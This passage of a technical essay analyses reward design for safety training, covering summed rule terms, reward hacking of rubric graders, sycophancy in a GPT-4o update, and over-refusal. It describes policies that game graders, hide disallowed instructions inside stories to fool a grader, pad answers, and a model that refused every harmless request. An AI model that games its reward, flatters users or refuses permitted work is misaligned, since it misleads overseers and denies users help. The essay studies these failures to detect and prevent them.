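The balance between the two terms can also shift because training succeeds. Under GRPO, a term has more influence the more it varies within a group of responses. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between one term and the normalised reward equals the term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum.

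Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge that had no part in training preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When they normalised each reward before adding them, the figure was 68.8%.

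Their experiments compare terms whose spreads differ from the start, but a rule term's spread changes during training. Early on, the responses to a harmful request include good refusals, bad refusals and forbidden content, so the rule term varies a lot and determines most of the update. Later, nearly every response may be an ideal refusal. Suppose three of them have base scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and identical rule scores of 1.5. Their totals are 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, which GRPO normalises to −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The ideal refusal, judgmental refusal and disallowed content received the same three values in the original example, but here the order depends only on differences of 0.1 in base score. The effect should be weaker in PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards prompt by prompt.

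From then on, most of the training signal comes from the base reward model, even on safety prompts. If it scores longer refusals higher, the policy will lengthen them until the rule term's penalty for more text equals the gain in base score. Suppose an extra sentence adds 0.2 to the base score and raises the grader's probability of "additional content" by 0.1, with a weight of −1.5 on that feature. The rule term falls by 0.15, so the total reward rises by 0.05 and the policy adds the sentence. Training then tends to settle on replies that the grader classifies with low confidence, and its mistakes matter most on those replies.

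### When the policy finds the grader's mistakes

An inflated base score and a grader error are much worse together than either is alone. Suppose the grader assigns a probability of only 0.3 to "disallowed" for the forbidden reply with a base score of 4.0, perhaps because the instructions appear inside a story. The penalty shrinks from 1.5 to 0.45, and the reply outscores the ideal refusal with a total of 3.55. Such a reply would now match the ideal refusal with a base score of only 2.95. Under the normal distribution above, about one forbidden reply in six scores that high, whereas only one in 44 reaches the base score needed under a correct grader.

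Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show how a policy exploits a grader over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of each prompt's criteria that the training grader marked as satisfied. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a panel of outside judges. The weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

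The share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected followed the same pattern in science as in the medical runs described earlier:

| Field | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some false credit would appear even if the policy had stopped learning, because random grading errors can turn a "no" into a "yes" between checkpoints. The rise in false credit is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its starting level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving to the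 end.

A grader that correctly grades about 83% of an untrained model's responses can still be wrong about most of the additional responses it credits after the model is trained. Similarly, a rule term's accuracy on its gold set may not hold for a trained model's responses.

Among 53,447 false credits, 36% came from accepting part of a criterion that had several parts, 35% from crediting something the response only implied or left out, and 29% from accepting a related idea or a loose match of topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Some of Mu and colleagues' propositions are open to the first type of mistake because they combine requirements. A soft refusal's apology has to acknowledge the user's emotional state, and a fully compliant answer has to be complete and accurate. Asking about each part separately would give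 the policy fewer ways to earn credit for meeting only part of a requirement.

### A planted mistake inside a sum

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a known mistake into the reward and watched what the policy did with it. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses

R = (score from an ordinary judge) + 0.5 · b

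where b is 1 if a second judge finds a planted trait in the response and 0 otherwise. The trait could be particular words, phrases of blessing, a set layout or praise of the response itself. This is the same form as base reward plus rule term, with one mistaken rule. The ordinary judge still grades against a rubric, so it stands in for a learned preference model only loosely.

Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and on health questions, with one trait per run. In the table, "onset" is the training step by which the total score had clearly diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the trait had become common among high-scoring responses. The percentages are scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on HealthBench.

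| Trait that earned the bonus | Onset, instructions | IFBench | Onset, health | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 33.3% | n/a | 47.4% |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3% | 91 | 44.4% |
| Blessings | never | not reported | 68 | 43.2% |
| Set layout | 301 | 27.3% | never | not reported |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7% | 460 | 36.1% |

The starting model scored 31.7% on IFBench and 42.8% on HealthBench, so training left the model worse than before in four of the six affected runs. Including a sound score in the summed reward didn't prevent this. The total rose while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell.

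When the policy starts exploiting a trait seems to depend on whether good responses already had it. The researchers computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means successful responses showed the trait more often than unsuccessful ones. Particular words had a ratio of 1.09 on instruction following, and the policy exploited them from step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 478. On both datasets, the policy exploited traits with higher ratios sooner, though six runs can't establish a general law. A larger bonus sped up the discovery of a trait but hardly changed how fast it spread afterwards.

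This suggests that a rule term's mistaken reward for something common in good refusals, such as a sympathetic phrase, would be noticeable early, while a mistaken reward for something rare could go unnoticed for hundreds of steps, and a short pilot run would miss it.

### Rules met to the letter

Even with a perfect grader, the policy can follow the rules exactly and still write worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare their medical model, trained with the strong grader, to the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

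On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02. The rubrics are the likely reason, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. This made adding material the easy way to score, and the responses grew longer and made more false claims. The researchers describe this as a correlation and didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

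The rules for hard refusals have the opposite bias because most of them forbid something, so a policy can't raise its score by padding a refusal. Its most likely shortcut is to answer every request with the same sentence. This is close to what the developer wanted, although a clarifying question would be more helpful to a user whose request is ambiguous.

The combined reward is more likely to favor a worse answer when the request is harmless. Suppose a user asks how to steal a base in baseball. An accurate answer gets 1.0 from the base reward model and a probability of 0.85 for "fully complies", while a padded answer that contains a false claim gets 1.3 and 0.95. If that probability has a weight of 1.5, the totals are 2.28 and 2.73. Two thirds of the worse answer's lead comes from the base reward model, and the rest comes from the rule term.

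### Changing the rules from step to step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random share of each prompt's criteria at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only on the steps that include that criterion. The method scores all responses in a group on the same criteria so that their rewards stay comparable.

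They also tracked the decline closely. Every 20 steps, the training grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored responses to prompts from a different benchmark. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B and no dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's rose to 72%. The table compares the peak with the average over steps 400 to 600, using the stronger judge's scores:

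| Share of criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it, and it barely changed the peaks. In both fields, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average of either dropout run. This comparison slightly favors early stopping because the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, but that alone can't explain the ten-point gap in science.

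Dropout also needs care when the reward includes a base score. On average, it reduces the rule term by the share of rules left out. Yang and colleagues can ignore this reduction because GRPO's normalisation cancels it when the rubric is the whole reward, but not when a base score is added. Leaving out half the rules in the worked example gives average totals of 1.75, 1.45 and 1.25, so the ideal refusal's lead over the disallowed reply drops from 2.0 to 0.5. On a step that leaves out both "refuses" and "disallowed", the disallowed reply scores 2.0 and the ideal refusal 1.0, so training pushes the policy towards the disallowed reply. A developer who tries dropout should apply it only to style rules and scale up the remaining weights.

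### How far these findings apply to a rule term

None of these three studies trained a model on refusals or added rules to a reward model learned from human preferences. Mahmoud's and Yang's teams used rubric scores alone, in medicine and science. CHERRL adds reward terms together, but none of them is a learned preference score. The three studies' percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a policy would fool the grader of a safety rule term.

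The basic mechanism should still apply. When the two terms are added, an exploit raises the total reward whenever it gains more from one term than it loses from the other. A base reward model can block an exploit of the rules, but only if it penalizes the exploit by more than the rule term rewards it. If it doesn't penalize the exploit, it offers no protection. The rule term can also protect against exploits of the base reward model, as when AutoRule's rule score seemed to slow the decline in its longer run.

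Fixed rules may be easier to exploit than rubrics written for single prompts. Yang and colleagues argue that a generic criterion is an especially stable target because one template can satisfy it on every prompt, and Mu and colleagues apply the same propositions to thousands of prompts. A template does little harm in hard refusals, but in responses about self-harm, a stock sentence about professional help could satisfy the rules without responding to what the user wrote.

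The evidence about unmeasured qualities probably transfers least. A general reward model partly rewards relevance and readability, which the rubrics mostly left out. It may also reward length, and adding it could then make the padding worse.

### Two cases from deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to the combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

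OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no formula or weights, so the episode supports the general concern but doesn't prove a mechanism. Ichihara's result shows one possible mechanism. If a developer adds a second, uncorrelated signal with the same standard deviation as the first, the first signal's correlation with the normalised total falls from 1 to 0.71, even though its weight hasn't changed.

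A reward based on user ratings could also outweigh a fitted rule term. In the worked example, if user ratings added 2.5 to the forbidden reply and nothing to a refusal, the forbidden reply would total 3.0 and the refusal 2.5. The rule weights were only large enough to correct the base model's errors, not those of the new signal, so a developer has to refit them after adding any reward.

OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no launch check for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. The testers had noticed a decline that the company's metrics did not measure.

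In the other case, OpenAI rewarded its models for adopting the tone of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

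The developers applied this reward only on prompts with the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without it. Reinforcement learning had apparently carried the habit to other prompts, and supervised training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it. This habit was harmless, but a rule term that rewards a style of refusal could spread that style to ordinary conversations in the same way. OpenAI found the cause, which would not have been visible in the combined total, by comparing the scores of responses with and without the words under each reward signal separately.

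### Watching a run and stepping in

The first precaution is therefore to record the base score, the rule term and each feature separately for each response type. If the base score rises by 0.6 and the rule term falls by 0.3, the total rises by 0.3, which looks healthy but hides the drop in the rule term. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on a sum of several rewards. The agent collected the easy rewards without finding correct answers, and its total reward rose as its accuracy on held-out questions fell.

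The separate records aren't enough to tell whether the grader is right, so the repeated outside grading recommended earlier remains necessary. A stronger model may be too expensive to use on every response. At 20 times the price, as Yang's team paid, grading one response in a hundred adds about a fifth to the grading bill. People or a separately trained reward model should also compare some ordinary answers, because a second grader that applies the same rules can't detect faults the rules don't cover.

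| Base score | Rule term | Outside check | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Finds more violations | The base score is outgrowing the penalty | Refit the weights, or cap the score of replies with disallowed content |
| Steady | Rising | Rejects many of the new credits | The policy is exploiting the grader | Repair the grading prompt or use a stronger grader |
| Rising | High and steady | Confirms the rules, but readers like the answers less | An unmeasured quality is declining | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add a rule or improve the base reward model |

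Comparing early responses with late ones detects exploitation better than reading each step separately. In CHERRL, an AI agent that searched the logs for changes between early and late responses dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across six runs. It saw only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. Monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

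A developer can also look for weaknesses before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that passes every criterion but contains a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. Judging with the resulting rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. On safety pairs, the gain was under two percentage points, from a baseline of 89.9%. For a combined reward, the attacking model should look for responses that violate the policy but still receive a higher total reward than an ideal refusal.

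When the outside check finds violations that score too high, the weights need refitting on the policy's own outputs. Unlike synthetic responses, these outputs have no known ranking, so experts or a trusted second grader have to rank them. Adding the forbidden reply with a base score of 4.0 to the worked example moves the weights from +1.5, −1.4 and −1.5 to +2.5, −1.4 and −2.5. The ideal refusal then totals 3.5, the judgmental refusal 2.5 and the forbidden reply 1.5.

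Refitting the weights is the wrong remedy if the grader makes errors. If it still gives that reply 0.3 for "disallowed", the fit can restore the order only by relying on the feature that works. This raises the weight on "refuses" to about +4.6, while "disallowed" stays near −1.4. A reply that apologises, says it can't help and then gives the instructions inside a story would then total about 6.2, given a base score of 2.0 and the same grading error. That is higher than the ideal refusal's 5.6. The developer should repair the grading prompt before fitting the weights.

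Shifting weight towards the rules that currently best separate the responses can also lower scores. Yang and Guo's team tested a method of this kind, and it scored 27.0% in medicine late in training, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights. They suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Stopping training early is the simplest protection, provided that the decision to stop is based on something other than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that takes little compute and needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in context, and the researchers compute the average log-probability per token that it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. If the average is −1.1 with the rubric and −1.3 without, the gap (without minus with) is −0.2. A gap close to zero means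 that the policy already writes as if the rubric were in context.

This gap followed the panel's score closely in every run, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. With a combined reward, a developer could use the gap to tell when the policy has stopped learning the rules, but not whether it has started to exploit the base reward model, so they would still need to compare ordinary answers before choosing a checkpoint.

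## When a rule term is the right tool

A developer whose chat model refuses requests badly can add a rule term, collect more human comparisons, or train the model on the written policy. The best argument for adding a rule term comes from a mistake Mu and colleagues made with human data.

### The model that refused everything

The first policy trained on human data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one in the comparisons. A simple calculation shows how that imbalance could have this effect.

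If a reward model gave every refusal the same bonus over other responses, whether or not the request was harmful, and refusals won three out of four comparisons, the best-fitting bonus under the Bradley–Terry formula would be ln 3, or about 1.1. A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it should learn a smaller bonus for clearly harmless requests. But refusals can dominate a policy's outputs without getting the highest score. They get about the same score every time, while a half-trained policy's answers vary in quality, so refusing can score higher on average than answering if a refusal's score is close to that of a good answer.

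The researchers found the fault only after reinforcement learning had finished. Their safety measure did not reveal it, because a model that refuses everything never writes forbidden content. Adding a bad refusal for every harmless prompt made the ratio one to one, which would reduce the bonus in the simple example to zero.

The balance of the comparisons matters much less with a rule term, because the term penalises any refusal of a harmless request that the grader detects, even if no annotator rated a similar refusal.

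The mistake is weaker evidence against human data than it first appears. The researchers fixed it without new ratings, because refusing a plainly harmless request is bad however the refusal is worded. In effect, they applied a rule through the data. They could also have caught the mistake before reinforcement learning by comparing the reward model's average scores for answers and refusals, a kind of check they use for a combined reward.

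### What a change of policy costs

The stronger argument for rules is that policies change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. Comparisons collected under one version of the spec can be out of date by the next.

Suppose a developer decides that replies about self-harm should link to an international directory of crisis lines. Mu and colleagues' rules already include a proposition about providing resources, but a soft refusal counts as better without them. The developer changes the proposition's role to "desired". The gold set needs no new labels, because the existing ones record whether a response provides resources, not whether it should. The synthetic data needs a new ideal response for each of the 479 soft-refusal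 prompts. Grading each response on 18 propositions takes about 8,600 grader calls in total, plus some resampling. Refitting the weights takes minutes.

Each rating from 1 to 7 in the human data reflects the old view of what a good reply contains. The developer would have to revisit about 2,050 ratings (four for each of 513 prompts), have annotators write or collect replies with the link, audit their work and retrain the reward model. Both methods then need another round of reinforcement learning, which may be the most expensive step.

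The change takes more work if the existing propositions are too broad. A rule that rewards any resource, for example, would also reward a US-only hotline number, so the developer would need to write a narrower proposition and a new grading prompt, then add another label to each of the 118 soft refusals in the gold set. This is still far less work than relabelling the comparisons.

Rule terms are quick to change, but a quick change can easily introduce a new error. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises rubrics during training and keeps a record of past revisions. In one example, a broad penalty on refusals reduced generic refusals to medical questions but later led to overly direct answers about risky doses. When over-refusal appeared again, the system used this record to write a narrower correction. The new version penalised a refusal only if the request was clearly benign and the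 reply offered neither a next step nor a reason for caution, and it rewarded standard guidance that explains when to seek help. Someone correcting a rule term by hand would need a similar record, because a test set built around the new failure may not reveal the old one.

### Where rules and graders fall short

Rules are difficult to write for subjective tasks. Mu and colleagues also warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's feedback reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases. They recommend measuring those biases and suggest keeping some human data in the reward.

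Annotators have biases too, but they partly disagree with each other, and their disagreements can reveal an unclear instruction. A single grader applies the same bias to every response. If it missed condescension more often in Hindi than in English, the policy would receive less correction for it in Hindi conversations, and the gold set could reveal this only if it contained enough Hindi replies.

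Small expert-made test sets can also miss a whole type of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a language-model critic to find safety violations while a model writes, so that the model can learn to go back and replace the unsafe part. Its developers checked the critic on 100 handmade examples, and three versions of the grading prompt scored between 97.6% and 98.0%. All 100 examples are rated by severity (43 high, 38 medium and 19 low). If every example contains a violation, the test cannot measure false alarms, the errors most likely to cause over-refusal.

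### Putting the policy into data or reasoning

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, also replaces much of the human feedback with a language model's judgements. A model uses written principles to generate training data, including comparisons that developers use to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. They needed much more detailed rules about which requests to refuse and in what style.

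That objection applies to vague principles rather than to synthetic comparisons, since a developer could generate comparisons from detailed rules. Mu and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that any method that turns instructions into comparisons has to cover every instruction and keep the examples balanced, whether people or models make the comparisons. A synthetic dataset with too few bad refusals could therefore produce another model that refuses everything. This would be easier to fix than the same gap in human-made comparisons, because the developer could generate the missing examples.

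OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the method behind the safety training of its o1 and o3 reasoning models, teaches the policy to think about the rules before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* outlines the procedure:

1. The developer adds the relevant part of the written policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model thinks through the policy and answers.
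3. A judge model that can also read the policy removes unsafe answers.
4. The developer trains the policy on the original prompt, without the added text, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer.

The trained model has to recall the policy by itself. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for refusing or complying correctly.

With deliberative alignment, a model can apply a principle to a request that nobody listed, which is an advantage over a rule term. But OpenAI says the method is not a complete solution, because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The model must also recall the principles accurately. If a detail such as "no reasons in a hard refusal" matters on every prompt, rewarding it directly is simpler.

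Reasoning about safety can become too cautious. Kim and Kumar reward a model's reasoning and its final answer differently, so that the two rewards compete. The model learns to work through a risky line of thought, rather than abandon it at once, and still give a safe answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best trade-off between safety and refusals among the open models of its class that they tested, including the closest earlier method, TARS. This suggests that some over-refusal comes from cutting the reasoning short, which rules about the final reply would correct only indirectly.

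### When the request doesn't settle the response type

Mu and colleagues assume, for every rule term in their experiments, that a prompt calls for one known type of response. In August 2025, OpenAI published a method for GPT-5 that does not rely on this assumption. For a dual-use request, one with both legitimate and harmful applications, the right response may be a general answer without details, rather than refusal or full compliance.

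Refusal training also makes a model sensitive to how a request is worded. In OpenAI's example, two prompts ask for the same technical details, but o3 answered the one that reads like an engineering calculation in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one outright. A person with bad intentions only has to word the request neutrally, and someone with a legitimate need may be refused because of their phrasing.

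Safe-completion training judges the output instead. The reward is

r = h · s

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for none, and h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and explaining a refusal clearly. With invented scores, the replies to one dual-use request might compare as follows:

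| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance, slightly too specific | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| General guidance | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Refusing outright and giving everything away earn the policy equally little reward. The slightly too specific reply earns the most, because its helpfulness is 17% higher and its safety only 10% lower. Multiplying helpfulness by safety blocks severe violations but still allows small ones in exchange for more help. A developer could prevent this by squaring the safety score s, which would lower that reply's reward to 0.57.

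### How well safe-completions worked

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with four replies to each. A model grader rated the safe-completion version safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe replies scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

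The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale, which gives a hard refusal a 1 and a reply with safety education or general guidance a 2. A lecture about the health effects of smoking could therefore score higher than a brief, polite refusal, whereas Mu and colleagues' rules would rank the refusal higher.

People also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names. The last column excludes ties:

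| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

This is better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgement of what was helpful. In the controlled test, the share of replies rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is consistent with this, but those models differ in much more than safety training.

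OpenAI also reports that when safe-completion models made mistakes, the mistakes were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages can mislead, because a model can lower them by adding mild violations without removing any severe ones. The human ratings cover every reply, so they don't have this problem.

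In the controlled test, however, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, according to the model grader. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less severe. A reward that trades a little safety for more help could produce this result, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### What remains of the earlier method

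Both methods start from a written policy for each category of harm and use models to grade replies. Both also keep a score for safety and one for helpfulness. The main differences lie in what the graders look for and how their scores enter the reward:

| | Rule term | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of response | Set for each prompt before training | Chosen by the model as it answers |
| Safety grade | Many yes-or-no propositions | One score that reflects severity |
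| Combination | Sum with fitted weights | Product without fitted weights |
| Refusal that adds alternatives | Penalised as additional content | Rewarded as indirect help |

During supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to choose among fixed response types: a direct answer, a safe-completion that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that redirects the user. Intent also still matters in the clearest cases. If a user states a plan to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is to refuse courteously, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

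The last row of the table matters most to anyone moving from one method to the other, because the rules have to change with the target. Keeping the old rules for hard refusals would penalise the explanations and alternatives that the new reward encourages.

A developer could instead extend the rule term to cover restricted answers, with propositions such as "gives step-by-step instructions" or "states exact quantities". This might work within one narrow field but would be difficult across many, because the same amount of detail can be harmless in cooking and dangerous in chemistry. A grader that uses the policy for the category to rate severity can take this into account, but this leaves more to the grader's discretion.

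OpenAI's comparison doesn't show that multiplying reward terms works better than adding them with fitted weights. The baseline used refusal-oriented training, so the experiment changed both the desired behaviour and the reward. It also measured safety and helpfulness but not tone, which Mu and colleagues' rule term affected most.

### A preference model and a critic

Google's approach for Gemini has components closer to those of a learned reward with a rule term. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a reward that combines a Data Reward Model, which learns from human preferences, with a Critic, a prompted language model that grades responses against rubrics written in advance. The report gives the same practical reason for the Critic that Mu and colleagues give for rules: it needs no additional data, and developers can revise the rubric offline. Google doesn't explain in its account of safety training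 how the two scores are combined, so outsiders can't tell whether it adds them, fits weights to them or lets one override the other.

Gemini's written aims address both faults that rule terms are meant to correct. Gemini should refuse only if no reply can meet the user's goals within the policy, and it should word any refusal respectfully, without assumptions about the user's intent. According to the report, the 2.0 models over-refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer policy violations on English text, but its score for helpfulness and following instructions was 13.2% lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash, and its helpfulness score was 13.6% higher.

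Those figures show that Google recovered helpfulness while keeping much of the safety gain. We can't tell from them whether the Critic was responsible, because the models differ in many ways and the report has no run without the Critic. Google also used supervised examples, some of them from methods "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", so it used rules in both the data and the reward.

### Rules for what an agent does

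Rules have a further advantage when a model acts through tools, because a program can check many of its actions. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 2,353 synthetic tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign). GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each task, covering the safety of the tools used, the inputs given to them, the safety of the reply, and helpfulness. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, each from −1 to 1.

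A typical criterion is whether the agent called a required tool. Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which needs a judge model. A policy can still exploit a badly written criterion, but it can't use persuasive text to get false credit from a program, as it might from a language-model grader.

The table compares RUBAS with a simpler reward based on an earlier rule-based method. The simpler reward gives credit for using a tool on benign tasks, using only safe tools on sensitive ones, and refusing without using tools on harmful ones. "Average risk" is the mean score across four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and the last column shows results on a test of ordinary function calling.

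| Model and training | Average risk | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, simple rules | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, simple rules | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, simple rules | 24.6% | 0.0% |
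| GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

RUBAS clearly helped the smaller Qwen model, but on the larger one it beat the simple rules by less than two points. When GLM was trained with the simple rules, its risk score fell because the model had stopped working properly, and the same failure occurred with two more random seeds. A safety score is therefore of little use without a check that the agent can still do its job.

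Loye and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time. Removing the part that scored the reply's safety lowered the overall safety score by 12 points. Removing the helpfulness part made the agent slightly safer but lowered its function-calling score by about two points. Fixed weights scored between 0.1 and 3 points higher on safety than weights that a language model chose for each task.

RUBAS has no base reward model whose errors the weights must correct, so this result doesn't weaken the case for fitting the weights of a rule term. RUBAS also provides little evidence about over-refusal, because the function-calling test measures whether an agent can use tools, not whether it refuses harmless tasks that look risky.

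### A public policy without a training recipe

OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep the exact training recipe for any behaviour out of it, because recipes can change while the desired behaviour stays the same. OpenAI also says that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques. Readers therefore can't tell from the Model Spec whether OpenAI still adds a fitted rule term for its current models.

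OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec is relevant to what such rules should contain. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company dropped most of its style rules, acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and was testing new ways to teach the values behind it.

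Fewer public style rules could reduce the need for propositions about apologies and wording. In its March article, OpenAI had already said that some detailed policies exist because earlier models couldn't reliably work out the right behaviour from principles, and that this was becoming less true. But it also argued that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. A capable model might work out on its own that lectures annoy people, but it would still need to be told what medical or legal advice a particular company has decided to allow.

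Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the updated spec's values as still being principles and rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A rule term would have the same weakness if its worked examples and gold set contained only blatant lectures and perfect refusals, because they couldn't show how the grader treats a reply with one mildly disapproving phrase.

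OpenAI's March article has a less clear-cut example, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply notes that the industry is heavily regulated and provides the plan, while the unacceptable one says the user must address ethical concerns first. Both mention a difficulty with the business, so a grader has to distinguish relevant information from moralising. Pairs like this would make good tests for a proposition about judgmental language.

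### Choosing for a particular fault

A developer can quickly test whether a fault suits a rule by having two experts judge the same 50 replies against the proposition. If they agree on 48, the rule is probably clear enough for a grader. If they agree on only 35, a grader that matched the first expert perfectly would be wrong on 15 by the second expert's standard. The developer should then clarify the policy or, if the quality is a matter of taste, collect comparisons from many people.

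The same experts can check whether the prompt determines the type of response. Before seeing any replies, they write down what the model should do for each request. If they often answer "it depends how much detail the reply gives", a severity score of the kind used for safe-completions will probably work better than fixed response types.

| Fault | First method to try |
|---|---|
| Preachy or long-winded refusals | Rule term |
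| Refusals of harmless requests in a known category | Rule term, with checked prompt labels |
| Safe but dull or confusing answers | More human comparisons |
| Too much or too little detail on dual-use requests | Severity and helpfulness scores |
| Poor decisions on requests that no rule covers | Training on the written policy |
| Unsafe use of tools | Criteria that a program can check |

A developer can combine these methods, for example by training the policy to reason about the written rules, using human comparisons for the general quality of answers, and keeping a small rule term for tone. The rule term is often the easiest part to try first, because fitting it and testing it on held-out responses takes no reinforcement learning. If the combined reward still ranks the responses badly, the developer has lost only some preparation time.

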